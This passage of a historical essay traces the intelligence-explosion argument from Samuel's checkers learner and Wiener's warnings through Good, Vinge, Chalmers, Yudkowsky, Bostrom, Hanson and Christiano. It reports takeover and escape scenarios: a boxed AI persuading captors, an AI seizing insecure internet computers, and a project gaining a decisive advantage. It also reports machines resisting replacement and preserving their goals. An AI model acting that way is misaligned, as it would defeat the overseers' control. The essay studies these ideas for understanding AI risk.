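- Alpha saved the score it had given to a position.
- At its next move, it looked ahead from the new position and calculated a score from what it found there.
- If the later score was higher, Alpha had probably undervalued the earlier position. Features that had counted in its favour then deserved more weight, and features that had counted against it deserved less. If the later score was lower, the reverse applied.
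- Because one move proves little, the program kept a running record of how well each feature had agreed with these corrections, and set the weights from that record.

If Alpha won the game, Beta took over its weights. If Alpha lost three times, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero, because the losses suggested that its learning had gone wrong. The program used 16 features at a time from a list of 38 that Samuel had supplied. It replaced the weakest ones and moved them to the back of the queue of unused features.

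Alpha played extremely poorly in its first seven games. After 28 games, people who had played against it described it as a better-than-average player, though it still could not win a standard ending with two kings against one. At least 20 different features had held the largest weight at some point, and Samuel called the learning "quite erratic".

The program never altered the weight on piece advantage, which rewarded it for having more pieces than its opponent. Samuel fixed this term to give the program a goal. Without it, the program might have settled on a constant score, such as the number of squares on the board, which would have made every prediction perfect without improving its play. If he had reversed the term's sign, the program would have learned to play better and better "give-away" checkers, in which the aim is to lose one's pieces.

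The learning procedure that improved the program's play was also fixed, except when Samuel changed it. After the first 28 games he made several repairs. For example, bad play by an opponent had often caused the program to make large, misguided corrections, so he reduced them in those cases. In the next 28 games Alpha won 18, lost 4 and drew 6, compared with 16 wins and 12 losses before, although the two sets of results are not strictly comparable. Samuel also wanted the program to invent its own features instead of choosing from his list, but he had found no satisfactory way to make it do so.

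### Wiener and Samuel in *Science*

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In May 1960 the journal *Science* published his article *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, which used IBM's checkers program as a main example. Wiener wanted to refute the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it, and that people can therefore always step in and change what it does.

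Wiener granted that people might eventually understand any machine they could build, but they might not understand it in time. A driver who reacts too slowly hits the wall even if the brakes work. Learning made this worse, he argued, because the designer of a machine that revised its own policy could not clearly see how it reached its conclusions. If it also worked faster than people could follow, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off".

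Wiener also worried that a machine would pursue exactly the goal people had given it. The owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output might go bankrupt before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. A machine that learned to fight a nuclear war would have to train on war games rather than real wars. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points even if the country did not survive. He concluded that people had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

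Samuel replied in *Science* that September. *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, on Today in Science History, quotes him as writing that a machine "is not a genie". He said it has no will and, malfunctions aside, produces only what people have put in. Any intentions it seemed to have were the programmer's, or were derived from them by rules the programmer had specified. Samuel accepted that a program might one day modify its own rules, or that one machine might design a more capable one. But he insisted that no machine could do either until somebody had told it how to proceed.

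This was a fair description of Samuel's own program. He had chosen its goal, written its list of features and specified how every weight could change. Wiener went too far when he wrote that such programs "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their makers. Samuel could not predict the checkers program's moves, but it usually took about 30 seconds over each one, and he could stop it, adjust it or restore it to an earlier state whenever he liked.

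But Wiener was right that the programmer's understanding could lag behind the machine. Samuel had to run the program to discover which features it would favour. A programming error also stopped Beta from taking over Alpha's weights during part of his second series of games, so even the learning procedure was not doing what he intended. Because the program only played checkers, the error did no more than make some of his results less tidy.

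Samuel and Wiener meant different things by what people "put in" to a machine. Samuel included everything that followed from the instructions, however long the chain of steps, while Wiener counted only what the designer knew in time to act. The checkers program fits both accounts, because its final weights followed entirely from Samuel's rules and the games it played, but he did not know those weights in advance.

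Samuel's point that machines have no will did not answer Wiener's main argument either. The bottle factory could ruin its owner without having a will, and a single wrong sign, put in by Samuel himself, would have made his program play give-away checkers. Wiener had partly invited Samuel's reply by comparing intelligent machines to clever slaves who come to dominate their masters, but his warnings about speed and badly chosen goals did not depend on that comparison.

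Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he wrote that artificial intelligence was "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In 1981, commenting in *The Future of Automatic Machinery* on one of Wiener's earlier papers, he still referred to Wiener's "later obsession with the dangers of automation".

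## The argument that a machine could design a better machine

Samuel had insisted that no machine could design a more capable one until somebody told it how to proceed. I. J. Good thought that a clever enough machine would need very little instruction. If it could outdo people at every kind of thinking, it could also outdo them at designing machines and work out the next design itself.

### Good's argument

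An early version of the argument appears in a report Good wrote for IBM, which hired him as a consultant for a few weeks in 1958 and 1959. According to the IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good*, his work there included evaluating the Perceptron, an early artificial neural network. Good (1959) suggested that once people had a good enough machine, perhaps costing $100 million, they could have it design a better one. An "explosion" would then follow, and machines would take over all the problems of science and technology. He thought this might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

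In the same report, Good distinguished learning from learning to learn. An organisation learns, he wrote, if it uses experience to improve its procedure for reaching some aim. The method it uses to change that procedure is also a procedure, which he called type II, and experience might improve that too. A junk mail filter learns only in the ordinary sense, because its type II procedure stays fixed. Good did not use this distinction when he discussed the intelligence explosion, in which machines improve by designing other machines.

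In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good described how people might build a machine that could design a better one. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the potential intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense, people could probably then build one with the potential of a human baby, and for a little more, one with the potential of the baby Newton. They could educate this machine, teach it how its own parts worked, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Science would then develop "explosively", far faster than any science ever had.

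The version that people usually quote comes from Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). It has four steps:

1. By definition, an ultraintelligent machine far outdoes even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. So there would be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

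Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" happen. But his definition and the fact that design is an intellectual activity establish only that the machine would be a better designer than people. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers filled in some of the missing reasoning. If people designed the first such machine, that machine, being a better designer than they are, could design one more intelligent than itself. The new machine could do the same, and so on. This gives a reason to expect a series of increasingly intelligent machines, but it doesn't settle how much better each one would be or how long it would take to build.

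None of these steps requires the ultraintelligent machine to change its own code, because it designs a successor. Good brought up self-improvement only as an alternative for a machine unwilling to design its replacement. In 1962 he worried that a "selfish" machine might not want to replace itself with a better one, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. In 1965 he mentioned a science fiction story in which a machine refused to design a better machine because doing so would put it out of a job. He answered that this machine could gradually improve itself by acquiring new equipment.

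Good's argument also assumed that people could build the first ultraintelligent machine. B. V. Bowden, a British computing pioneer, had said on television in 1962 that building a machine as intelligent as a person would be pointless, since people could make human brains more easily "by the usual method". Good replied that Bowden had overlooked the intelligence explosion. He agreed that a machine of ordinary human ability would be a waste of money, but thought it fairly probable that doubling the cost would make it ultraintelligent, though he gave no evidence for this figure. In 1962 he had also considered that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, which would leave people with machines that were very useful for looking things up but uninspired at everything else, but he thought this unlikely.

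### What else Good wrote

The 1965 paper opens with a sentence that people seldom quote: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." Good also wrote that people would not have to invent anything after the first ultraintelligent machine, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People tend to leave out this condition. Chalmers's quotation, for instance, stops just before it. The condition is demanding because people would be relying on the machine to tell them how to control it, so it would have to cooperate before they knew how to make it do so.

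Good was unsure whether the machine would benefit humanity. He cited an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world, and thought an ultraintelligent machine would be worth far more, "although the sign is uncertain". The machine might give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely, or make it redundant. In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), Good proposed an association to deal with the dangers.

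Most of the 1965 paper is about brains and neural networks. Good believed that the first ultraintelligent machine would probably contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", perhaps with tiny radio transmitters to connect its artificial neurons. It would learn from reward and punishment, as a child does, and pick up the meanings of words for itself, so its instructors would not have to solve every problem about meaning first. He expected it to be very good with language. These predictions have proved much more accurate than his dates. In 1962 he guessed that the explosion would come in 1978, and in 1965 he thought it more likely than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the century.

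Good apparently became much gloomier in old age. *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from the documentary filmmaker Barrat's book *Our Final Invention*, describes a short third-person biography that Good wrote at the request of the IEEE Computer Society, which gave him its Computer Pioneer Award in 1998. Nobody read it out at the ceremony, but Good's longtime assistant, Leslie Pendleton, gave Barrat a copy after Good's death. In it Good quoted his opening sentence about survival and wrote that he "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction'". He thought that international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and compared people to lemmings.

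Barrat calls this a U-turn, and it does reverse the opening sentence of Good's 1965 paper. But Good had named extermination as a possible outcome in 1959, so he already knew of the danger when he wrote that sentence. He did not withdraw any step of his argument for an intelligence explosion, but by 1998 the behaviour of competing countries had changed his mind about which outcome was more likely.

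### Campbell, Minsky and Vinge

Science fiction had machines designing better machines more than thirty years before Good's paper. *The Last Evolution* (Campbell, 1932) describes a future in which intelligent machines support a small and mostly idle human population. When aliens attack, the machines pool their scientific knowledge to build a new thinking machine, F-1. It burns out its own generators designing and building F-2, which decides that repairing F-1 isn't worth the trouble because "my type is better". F-2 then builds two beings of pure energy. The first turns on F-2, which destroys it, and the second drives the aliens away. By then the aliens have killed almost all the humans, despite the machines' efforts to save them.

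Each of Campbell's machines makes a successor better than itself, as in Good's argument but not in Turing's 1951 forecast. Campbell also included a successor that attacks its maker, which Good's 1965 paper does not discuss.

Marvin Minsky, one of the organisers of the Dartmouth project, discussed self-improving programs in an article for Scientific American, part of which the magazine reprints in *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966*. He thought that a program could improve itself substantially only if it had some understanding of how it solved problems and could recognise an improvement. EDSAC's adding loop had neither ability. Minsky saw no reason why a machine could not have both, but said that the programs of 1966 could improve only programs much simpler than themselves. Once programs could really improve themselves, he expected "a rapid evolutionary process". Yampolskiy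 quotes his further point that the machine would improve its model of itself along with everything else. Minsky was not sure that people could keep control of such machines, or would want to.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, brought the idea to a wider audience. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he wrote that progress would speed up once minds greater than human ones were driving it, and that it would probably include the creation of still more intelligent minds "on a still-shorter time scale". He called this the Singularity because he thought people's models of the future would stop working at that point. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it could come through AI, large computer networks, closer links between people and computers, or biological improvements to the human brain.

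Vinge thought Good had understood the runaway process but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. He wrote that a machine of the kind Good described would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. He also doubted that people could keep one locked up. He asked readers to imagine being confined to a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did. He argued that a prisoner in that position, given several years of their own time, could surely think of helpful-sounding advice that would lead to an escape.

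Vinge went further than Good's four steps by claiming that the intervals between generations of machines would get shorter and shorter. He supported this with an analogy to people's advantage over animals. Animals adapt to new problems mostly at the speed of natural selection, while people can try out ideas in their heads thousands of times faster, and a faster mind would bring another speed-up. The analogy makes a large speed-up plausible, but it doesn't show that each generation of machines would arrive sooner than the last.

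### Chalmers's version

Chalmers set out to make the argument precise enough for opponents to see which part they had to deny. He defined three levels of machine intelligence:

- AI is at least as intelligent as an average human.
- AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- AI++ is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

His argument has three premises: there will be AI before long, AI+ will follow soon after AI, and AI++ will follow soon after AI+. He used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops an intelligent system from using its ability to create other intelligent systems.

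Chalmers gave two arguments that AI would arrive. The first is that the brain appears to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do the same much faster. He admitted that every approach to AI had so far proved surprisingly difficult.

The move from AI to AI+ depends on an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but it isn't extendible, since parents who get better at conceiving don't have cleverer babies. Simulating a brain may not be extendible either, because making the simulation more accurate brings it closer to the original brain without making it more intelligent. Machine learning is more promising, because developers can improve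 the learning procedure and train the system for longer. Chalmers thought that if people built AI by a method that wasn't extendible, that AI would at least help them find one that was.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected to this part of the argument. He defined an extendible method as one in which each new program must quickly solve every problem of a given size in a famously hard class, and the size increases at each step. Most computer scientists doubt that any program can do this. Muehlhauser (2012) replied that an intelligence explosion doesn't require it, because the program would only have to improve until it vastly outperformed people, who can't solve all those problems quickly either.

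The move from AI+ to AI++ is Good's explosion, and Chalmers found its "most crucial assumption" there. He called it the proportionality thesis. It holds that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Let G(x) be the intelligence of a system x, and G′(x) the intelligence of the best system that x could create. Then if a is more intelligent than b,

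G′(a) / G′(b) ≥ G(a) / G(b)

For example, suppose people score 100 and can build a machine that scores 110. The machine is 10% more intelligent than they are, so the best machine it can design must be at least 10% better than the best people can design, for a score of at least 121. The next scores at least 133, and the forty-ninth machine is more than a hundred times as intelligent as people.

If the thesis fails, the series can level off almost at once. Chalmers considered gains that halve with each generation, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%. Starting from 100, the scores would be 110, 115.5 and about 118, and they would never reach 122. Gains can also shrink slowly enough that the total has no upper limit, yet still not produce an explosion. If the gains were 10%, then a half, a third and a quarter of 10%, and so on, reaching a hundred times human intelligence would take about 60 billion billion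 generations.

Chalmers thought that diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, but that gains might well grow instead. He pointed out that the difference in ability between Turing and an average person was fairly small, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing of importance. This is some evidence that a little more talent can make a big difference to a design. But Turing's computer was not a better designer than Turing, so the example does not show whether the gains would continue from one designer to the next.

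The argument also depends on how intelligence is scored. Replacing the scores 100, 110 and 121 with their logarithms would give a series that rises by equal steps, each a smaller percentage of the total than the one before. The proportionality thesis would then be false, even though the machines had not changed. Chalmers recognised this and restricted his argument to scales that match people's ordinary judgements of intelligence reasonably well. He assumed that such a scale existed but did not supply one.

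Even if the thesis is true, defeaters could stop the series. Chalmers divided them into unfavourable circumstances, such as a war or a shortage of energy, and a lack of motivation. Prinz (2013), a critic of his argument, thought the most serious problem was circumstantial, since human life might end long before the machines arrived. Chalmers thought a lack of motivation was more likely to stop the series. People might decide not to build AI+, or might ban it. An AI+ might also decline to create a successor because it was against its interests, as Good's selfish machine had. When Chalmers discussed a ban with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, they agreed that the American government would not try one, because a foreign power might then get there first.

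### Whether intelligence is one quantity

*Against the singularity hypothesis* takes the quantity that is supposed to grow to be the general intelligence of artificial agents. Many people doubt that there is any such quantity. A person can be a brilliant mathematician and a poor judge of character, and there is no obvious way to weigh one ability against the other. Even if human abilities tend to go together, those of machines may not. If nobody can say whether one machine is more intelligent overall than another, the claim that each machine will be more intelligent than the last has no clear meaning. An audience member at one of Chalmers's talks complained, in a piece published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, that Chalmers had refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++. His 2010 paper does define them, but the definitions assume that intelligence can be measured on a single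 scale.

For the series to continue, each machine must also be better than the last at designing machines. Good's definition guarantees that the first ultraintelligent machine is a better designer than people, because it is better at everything, but the "better machines" it designs might be better only at something else, such as medicine or predicting the weather.

Chalmers's reply to the objection solves both problems. He dropped the single scale and let G stand for one particular ability, such as programming. The argument still works if a system with more of this ability can create a system with proportionately more of it again. So machines only need to get better at designing AI, whether or not anyone can rank them by intelligence. They don't have to start out ultraintelligent, either. Chalmers noted that a system well below human level overall could in principle begin the series if it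 was good enough at improving itself or designing others.

This makes the premises easier to accept, but it also weakens the conclusion. An explosion in the ability to design AI need not bring an explosion in the ability to do science, wage war or make peace. Chalmers called this a correlation obstacle. He thought it would probably not matter much, because a very good designer of AI could create other systems with the abilities it lacked, such as a machine that learned medicine well. He seemed less sure about wisdom and happiness, and called the extent of these correlations an open question.

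### Thinking and waiting

Good counted design as an intellectual activity, but designing a machine also involves building prototypes, running experiments and waiting for results. In the 1965 paper, he expected people to find the right settings for an artificial brain by successive approximation, "using speculation, theory, and experiment". He also expected the finished machine to need an education. If its successors needed one too, they would still take time to learn, however fast they could think.

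An argument about speed, which Chalmers quotes from a 1996 article by Yudkowsky, can be used to show the effect of a fixed delay. (Ray Solomonoff had made a similar argument in 1985, and Yudkowsky later stopped endorsing his own version.) Suppose that computers double in speed after every two years of work, as experienced by their designers. Once the designers are computers, the first doubling takes two years, the next one year, the next six months, and so on. However many doublings there are, they take less than four years in total. Now suppose that each generation of computers also takes six months to manufacture, however fast its designers think. Ten doublings then take about nine years, and successive doublings are never less than six months apart.

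Chalmers listed resource shortages among the things that might stop an explosion. He noted that most feedback loops in nature stop for this reason, but expected the available energy to last for many generations of AI+. He gave less attention to delays. In a note at the end of Good's 1962 chapter, the editor had suggested that some scientific problems might take even a very good AI a very long time. The editor's example, psychical research, was a poor choice, but problems in AI design could also take that long.

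A more intelligent designer could avoid some of the waiting by simulating experiments, much as Vinge described people trying out ideas in their heads, or by choosing its experiments so well that it needed fewer of them. But a simulation can only draw on what the designer already knows. To find out whether a new way of training an AI system works, the designer may have to train one, and that takes computer time.

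## Why self-improvement became central to arguments about AI risk

Good, Minsky and Vinge wrote about self-improving machines as a sideline. In the late 1990s, a few people began to think they could build such a machine themselves, and soon afterwards came to see it as a danger they had to prevent.

### From mailing lists to an institute

These people met mostly on internet mailing lists. One list, Extropians, was for people who hoped technology would free them from ageing and other biological limits. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Yudkowsky was 19 when a list he controlled, for "Singularitarians", opened in March 1999. SL4, short for "Shock Level Four", followed in February 2000. Its members discussed superintelligent AI and threats to humanity's survival.

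In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) proposed building a seed AI to create an intelligence greater than any human's. The seed AI would keep improving its own design until it could "decide what to do next". The goal looked achievable for a few people with little money because they would have to design only the seed.

In July 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with two supporters, Brian and Sabine Atkins. The institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), says its original goal was to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Yudkowsky had assumed that a more intelligent mind would also be more moral. Between 2000 and 2003 he decided this was wrong, and the institute turned to the problem of giving such a mind good goals.

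The institute still meant to build the machine, and its tax forms for 2000 to 2006 gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". "Friendly" was Yudkowsky's term for AI that benefits people and does not harm them. By 2010 the emphasis had changed, and *Reducing long-term catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2010) described the institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. The official mission included "self-improving" or "self-modifying" until 2012. Its 2013 replacement mentioned only "smarter-than-human intelligence".

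Yudkowsky first set out the danger at length in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001). He compared safety work to building a toll bridge. Someone forecasting the bridge's income should assume few drivers will use it, but the engineer should assume ten times the expected traffic, most of it heavy trucks. In the same way, he wrote, AI designers should plan for a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it within weeks or hours. They should also assume that the AI would change its own design without human help, and that even one irreversible mistake would be unacceptable.

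The bridge comparison is a good reason to prepare for a hard takeoff, but it isn't evidence that one will happen. Yudkowsky believed one would, and called it the most likely scenario. He also argued that an AI in charge of traffic might endanger a few million people, while a superintelligent one could affect billions, so a 0.1% chance of the second should count for about as much as the certainty of the first. By this reasoning, a reader could think an intelligence explosion very unlikely and still want somebody to work on the risk.

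### Omohundro and Bostrom

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued that self-improvement would arise even if nobody set out to build a seed AI. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) claimed that any sufficiently advanced system with goals will tend to study its own workings and improve them, unless its designers counteract the tendency. He called such tendencies "drives". Whatever a system is trying to achieve, a more capable version of it would probably achieve more. The same reasoning applies to staying switched on and to collecting resources, and *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (Omohundro, 2007) lists both among four drives, along with efficiency and creativity.

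In *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2009), Omohundro considered giving a system a kind of nausea at the thought of changing its own code. He thought the system would treat this as one more problem to solve. It could build another agent to run the changed code, or add a new layer of software on top of the old one and change only the new layer. He concluded that trying to stop such systems from improving themselves was hopeless.

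Omohundro's argument applies only to systems that plan ahead to reach goals. A junk mail filter would catch more junk if it rewrote itself well, but it doesn't make plans, so it has no reason to try. He explained why a machine might attempt self-improvement, but the danger of an intelligence explosion also depends on how well the attempt goes and how long it takes.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom brought these arguments together for a much larger audience. He distinguished a slow takeoff, lasting decades or centuries, from a moderate one of months or years and a fast one of days or less. He thought a slow takeoff was unlikely. An important point in his account is the "crossover", after which the AI contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does. He argued that a fast takeoff would probably give one project a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead big enough to take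 control of the world. If that project's AI had the wrong goals, nobody would be able to stop it.

### Why the idea is easy to believe

People have improved their thinking with writing, mathematics and science, but their brains have stayed much the same. Yudkowsky made this point in a 2008 post that appears in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). The first person to work out Bayes's theorem, a rule for revising beliefs in light of evidence, did not start following it automatically, because people cannot build a theorem into their own brains. A program, however, can read its own code, change a copy and test it, keeping the original unless the copy works better.

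Being able to read and change code is different from knowing how to improve it. EDSAC's programs could overwrite any of their own instructions, but they did not get better as a result. In a 2013 post about the same debate, an economist writing for Econlib agreed that it is easy to imagine someone clever enough to make himself cleverer, and then cleverer still. But he thought observation was a better guide to the world than imagination, and nobody had observed this happening.

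Two analogies made the idea more vivid. One was the chain reaction, which Turing had already applied to ideas in 1950. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The reaction dies out if every 100 neutrons lead to 99 in the next generation, but if they lead to 101, there are about 21,000 times as many neutrons after a thousand generations. A small change near the threshold therefore determines whether the reaction dies out or grows. An AI's improvements would grow in the same way if each led, on average, to slightly more than one further improvement of the same size.

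In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), Yudkowsky argued that more hardware alone might set off an explosion of self-improvement, just as adding uranium to a nuclear pile can set off a chain reaction. He imagined an AI running on a thousand processors, with improvements to make that would take fifty years at its current speed. The AI then takes over poorly defended computers on the internet, or rents much more computing power. If 10,000 times as much compute makes it only ten times as fast, the work takes five years instead of fifty, and each improvement applies to far more hardware.

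The analogy fails because improvements, unlike neutrons, are not interchangeable. An AI will probably find the easy ones first, so each improvement may lead to fewer new ones over time. Physicists building the first reactor could also see the threshold coming by counting neutrons, but in 2008 nobody had a comparable measurement for AI. Even in a reactor, the speed of growth depends on how long each generation takes. Operators can control a reactor because a small fraction of its neutrons arrive seconds late. An AI that had to spend months training each successor would have a much longer delay between generations.

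The other analogy was compound interest, which captures the difference between spending a gain and reinvesting it. But a bank pays the same rate on the millionth dollar as on the first, and improvements to software may not keep bringing the same return. *Why AI may not foom*, a post on the website LessWrong, points out that a program already running at 25% of the best possible efficiency can double its efficiency only twice. This limit applies to a program with a fixed task, but an AI might also learn new tasks.

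In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky argued that once improvements feed back into the improver, growth should either fizzle out or explode, and that a gentle takeoff would need just the right amount of diminishing returns. Compound interest also feeds back into itself, and it is usually slow. A reader replied that interest can accumulate at any rate, with no special value dividing slow growth from fast. Another asked how Yudkowsky could rule out a takeoff lasting six months when he admitted that he had no way to calculate the speed. He answered that the speeds people would find comfortable are a small part of the possible range, which is true but doesn't show which speeds are likely.

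### What the explosion did in the argument

Engineers usually make a technology safe by building it, seeing how it fails and repairing it. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, explains in its textbook that a fast takeoff might leave no time for this, so the safety measures would have to work from the start. Without an intelligence explosion, a badly chosen goal looks like an ordinary fault that developers would notice and fix. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that his argument did not require a takeoff of one week, and that two years would be fast enough. But people could notice a great deal in two years, so at that speed the argument also requires that they fail to agree on what to do, or fail to do it.

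Faster growth also turns a small lead into a large one. If two projects each double their AI's ability every year and one is six months ahead, its AI is about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. But suppose any AI that passes a certain threshold starts doubling its ability every week, and the leader passes it six months before its rival. When the rival reaches the threshold, the leader's AI is about 67 million times as capable as the rival's. This is why Yudkowsky could write in 2001 that the first such AI would, at least potentially, have nearly absolute physical power over the world. The calculation assumes that growth doesn't slow down and that the rival neither copies nor steals the leader's discovery.

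The idea of an intelligence explosion also made it reasonable to worry about AI while it was still weak. In 2001 no program could hold a sensible conversation, and at a steady rate of progress superintelligence would have been a long way off. But a seed AI might start with modest abilities and reach superintelligence quickly. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky told designers to assume that the process could begin in a system without general intelligence. In that case, harmless behaviour in current AI would be little evidence of how AI would behave even a week later. But by the time of *Hard Takeoff*, he expected the biggest jump to come once an AI could do AI theory well enough to rewrite the standard textbook. One reader pointed out that if the explosion couldn't start until then, people might have years or decades of warning.

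Finally, self-improvement raised the question of which goals the machine would end up with. A chess program whose only goal is to win has a reason not to replace itself with a version that aims for draws, because the new version would win fewer games. By this reasoning, a system that can choose its own changes will choose ones that keep its goals. Yudkowsky expected the usual case to be worse. The AI would first improve itself haphazardly, and its goals would drift. Once it became clever enough to preserve its goals, whichever ones it had by then would be permanent. A good goal would become permanent too, which was what the institute hoped for. Whether a program can prove that its successor will keep its goals is a difficult mathematical problem.

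### Hanson against Yudkowsky

In late 2008 Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about these ideas on Overcoming Bias, the blog they shared. They called a very fast takeoff "foom", after the sound of an explosion. Both expected machines to overtake people one day, but they disagreed about whether a single project might suddenly overtake everybody else. They debated this again in person in 2011.

Yudkowsky described his scenario with a borrowed phrase, "a brain in a box in a basement". A small team combines a few deep insights of its own with published research and builds an AI that can reprogram itself, and the AI then makes the remaining improvements. His main evidence was the evolution of the human brain. Natural selection had worked on human ancestors at a roughly constant rate, and the last stretch of progress had not taken exponentially longer than earlier ones. It produced a species that could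 build a civilisation, with a brain only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. He also thought AI projects were more like separate species than firms in an economy, because each wrote most of its own code and so would lose little by working alone.

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool. It makes tools that help its own staff make better tools, keeps the best ones to itself, and plans to continue until it can take over the world. He asked readers what would persuade them to invest. The closest real example he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that computers could help people improve computers. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and linked text in 1968. But the tools did not make the team hugely productive, even at making tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson thought this was because useful tools depend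 on thousands of small insights from a large community, as well as a few big ones.

Hanson also looked at the three biggest accelerations in human history. When humans appeared, they displaced their nearest rivals. He estimated that about half of farming's spread came from farmers taking over land and half from neighbours copying them. Edinburgh was among the first places to industrialise, but it never ruled the world. Hanson thought the winners' share had shrunk because information leaked more easily, and he expected it to keep leaking.

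Yudkowsky replied that the human mind has many visible flaws and that correcting them would improve it greatly. He guessed that scientists lose so much time to false leads, pet theories and trips to the bathroom that a mind without these problems could do the thinking part of science a thousand times faster. Hanson answered that seeing a flaw doesn't require knowing how to build something better, just as he could tell that a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car.

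This was the weakest part of Yudkowsky's case, because a list of flaws doesn't show how hard they are to fix. But Hanson argued from only three cases, and Yudkowsky wanted to add the origins of life and of the human mind. With so few examples, the forecast depended mostly on which ones a person thought relevant. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky later identified the key issue as something neither man had measured, the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much further improvement a mind gets from the thought it puts into improving itself.

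Hanson later collected fifteen reasons for doubt, which Muehlhauser (2016) quotes in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*. One is that in sixty years of AI research, a system's overall design had made only a modest difference to its performance. Another is that most research progress does not come from a few geniuses. Hanson compared the basement scenario to a comic-book plot with a super-villain. Muehlhauser, who had run Yudkowsky's institute, considered Hanson one of its best-informed critics. But he agreed with a reader that the works Hanson cited often supported his claims less strongly than his confident wording suggested.

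Later events fit Hanson's account better on who would build advanced AI. The strongest systems of the early 2020s came from several large companies with enormous computing bills, and none suddenly pulled far ahead of the rest of the world. But Hanson had also defended Cyc, a project to give a computer common sense by entering facts by hand, which Yudkowsky dismissed. Systems that learned for themselves did far better than Cyc. Yudkowsky had expected progress to depend on deep insights into the design of minds. He said in 2021 that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, had become capable and general sooner than the view he had defended against Hanson implied.

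### Risk without an explosion

Neural networks weakened one of the best reasons for believing in an intelligence explosion. A seed AI would have improved itself by reading and correcting its own code, but most of what a neural network has learned is stored in its weights, which neither people nor the network itself can read and correct the way a programmer corrects code. In the years after 2016, developers made better systems mainly by training new ones with more data and compute, which took months and a great deal of money.

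A reader of *Hard Takeoff* had predicted this in 2008. He expected a true AI's working code to be short and already efficient, and its "mind" to be a vast collection of learned numbers that it could not usefully rearrange. It might still build a better AI, he wrote, but "'self' part might not work". Another reader replied that building a better AI and improving oneself are much the same. That may be true of the final result, but a program can change a line of its code far faster than it can train a successor.

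Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, became the best-known defender of a gradual takeoff. In a 2018 essay, "Takeoff Speeds", he argued that before anyone builds an AI that is excellent at improving AI, someone will build one that is fairly good at it. People will use that one, and it will already be changing the world when the better one arrives. He suggested calling a takeoff slow if the world economy doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At about 3% growth a year, the economy takes more than twenty years to double, so even Christiano's "slow" takeoff would be faster than any growth in economic history. AI would also transform the economy sooner than in a fast takeoff, because the changes would begin well before superintelligence.

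Yudkowsky and Christiano went through the essay together in 2021. Yudkowsky still expected a sudden jump, though he was confident of this only for an AI far more capable than someone like von Neumann. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an article about the disagreement, a slow takeoff would let people test AIs slightly below human level and bring in governments, but so many companies and countries would be involved that nobody would be in charge.

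Other writers made arguments for AI risk that did not depend on an intelligence explosion. Christiano described in 2019 how people might hand more and more decisions to AI systems that pursue easily measured targets, until nobody could take the decisions back. Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that people could lose control to AIs much as gorillas lost control to humans, if the AIs were far more intelligent and pursued large goals of their own. He expected AIs to help build their successors, but his case did not require a sudden takeoff. In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided the argument into six steps, none of which was an intelligence explosion. Two of the steps were that people will have strong reasons to build AI that can plan, and that some of this AI will seek power they did not mean to give it. He put the chance of a catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5%, and later at more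 than 10%.

The arguments differ a good deal in how far they depend on recursive self-improvement:

| Argument | Does it need recursive self-improvement? |
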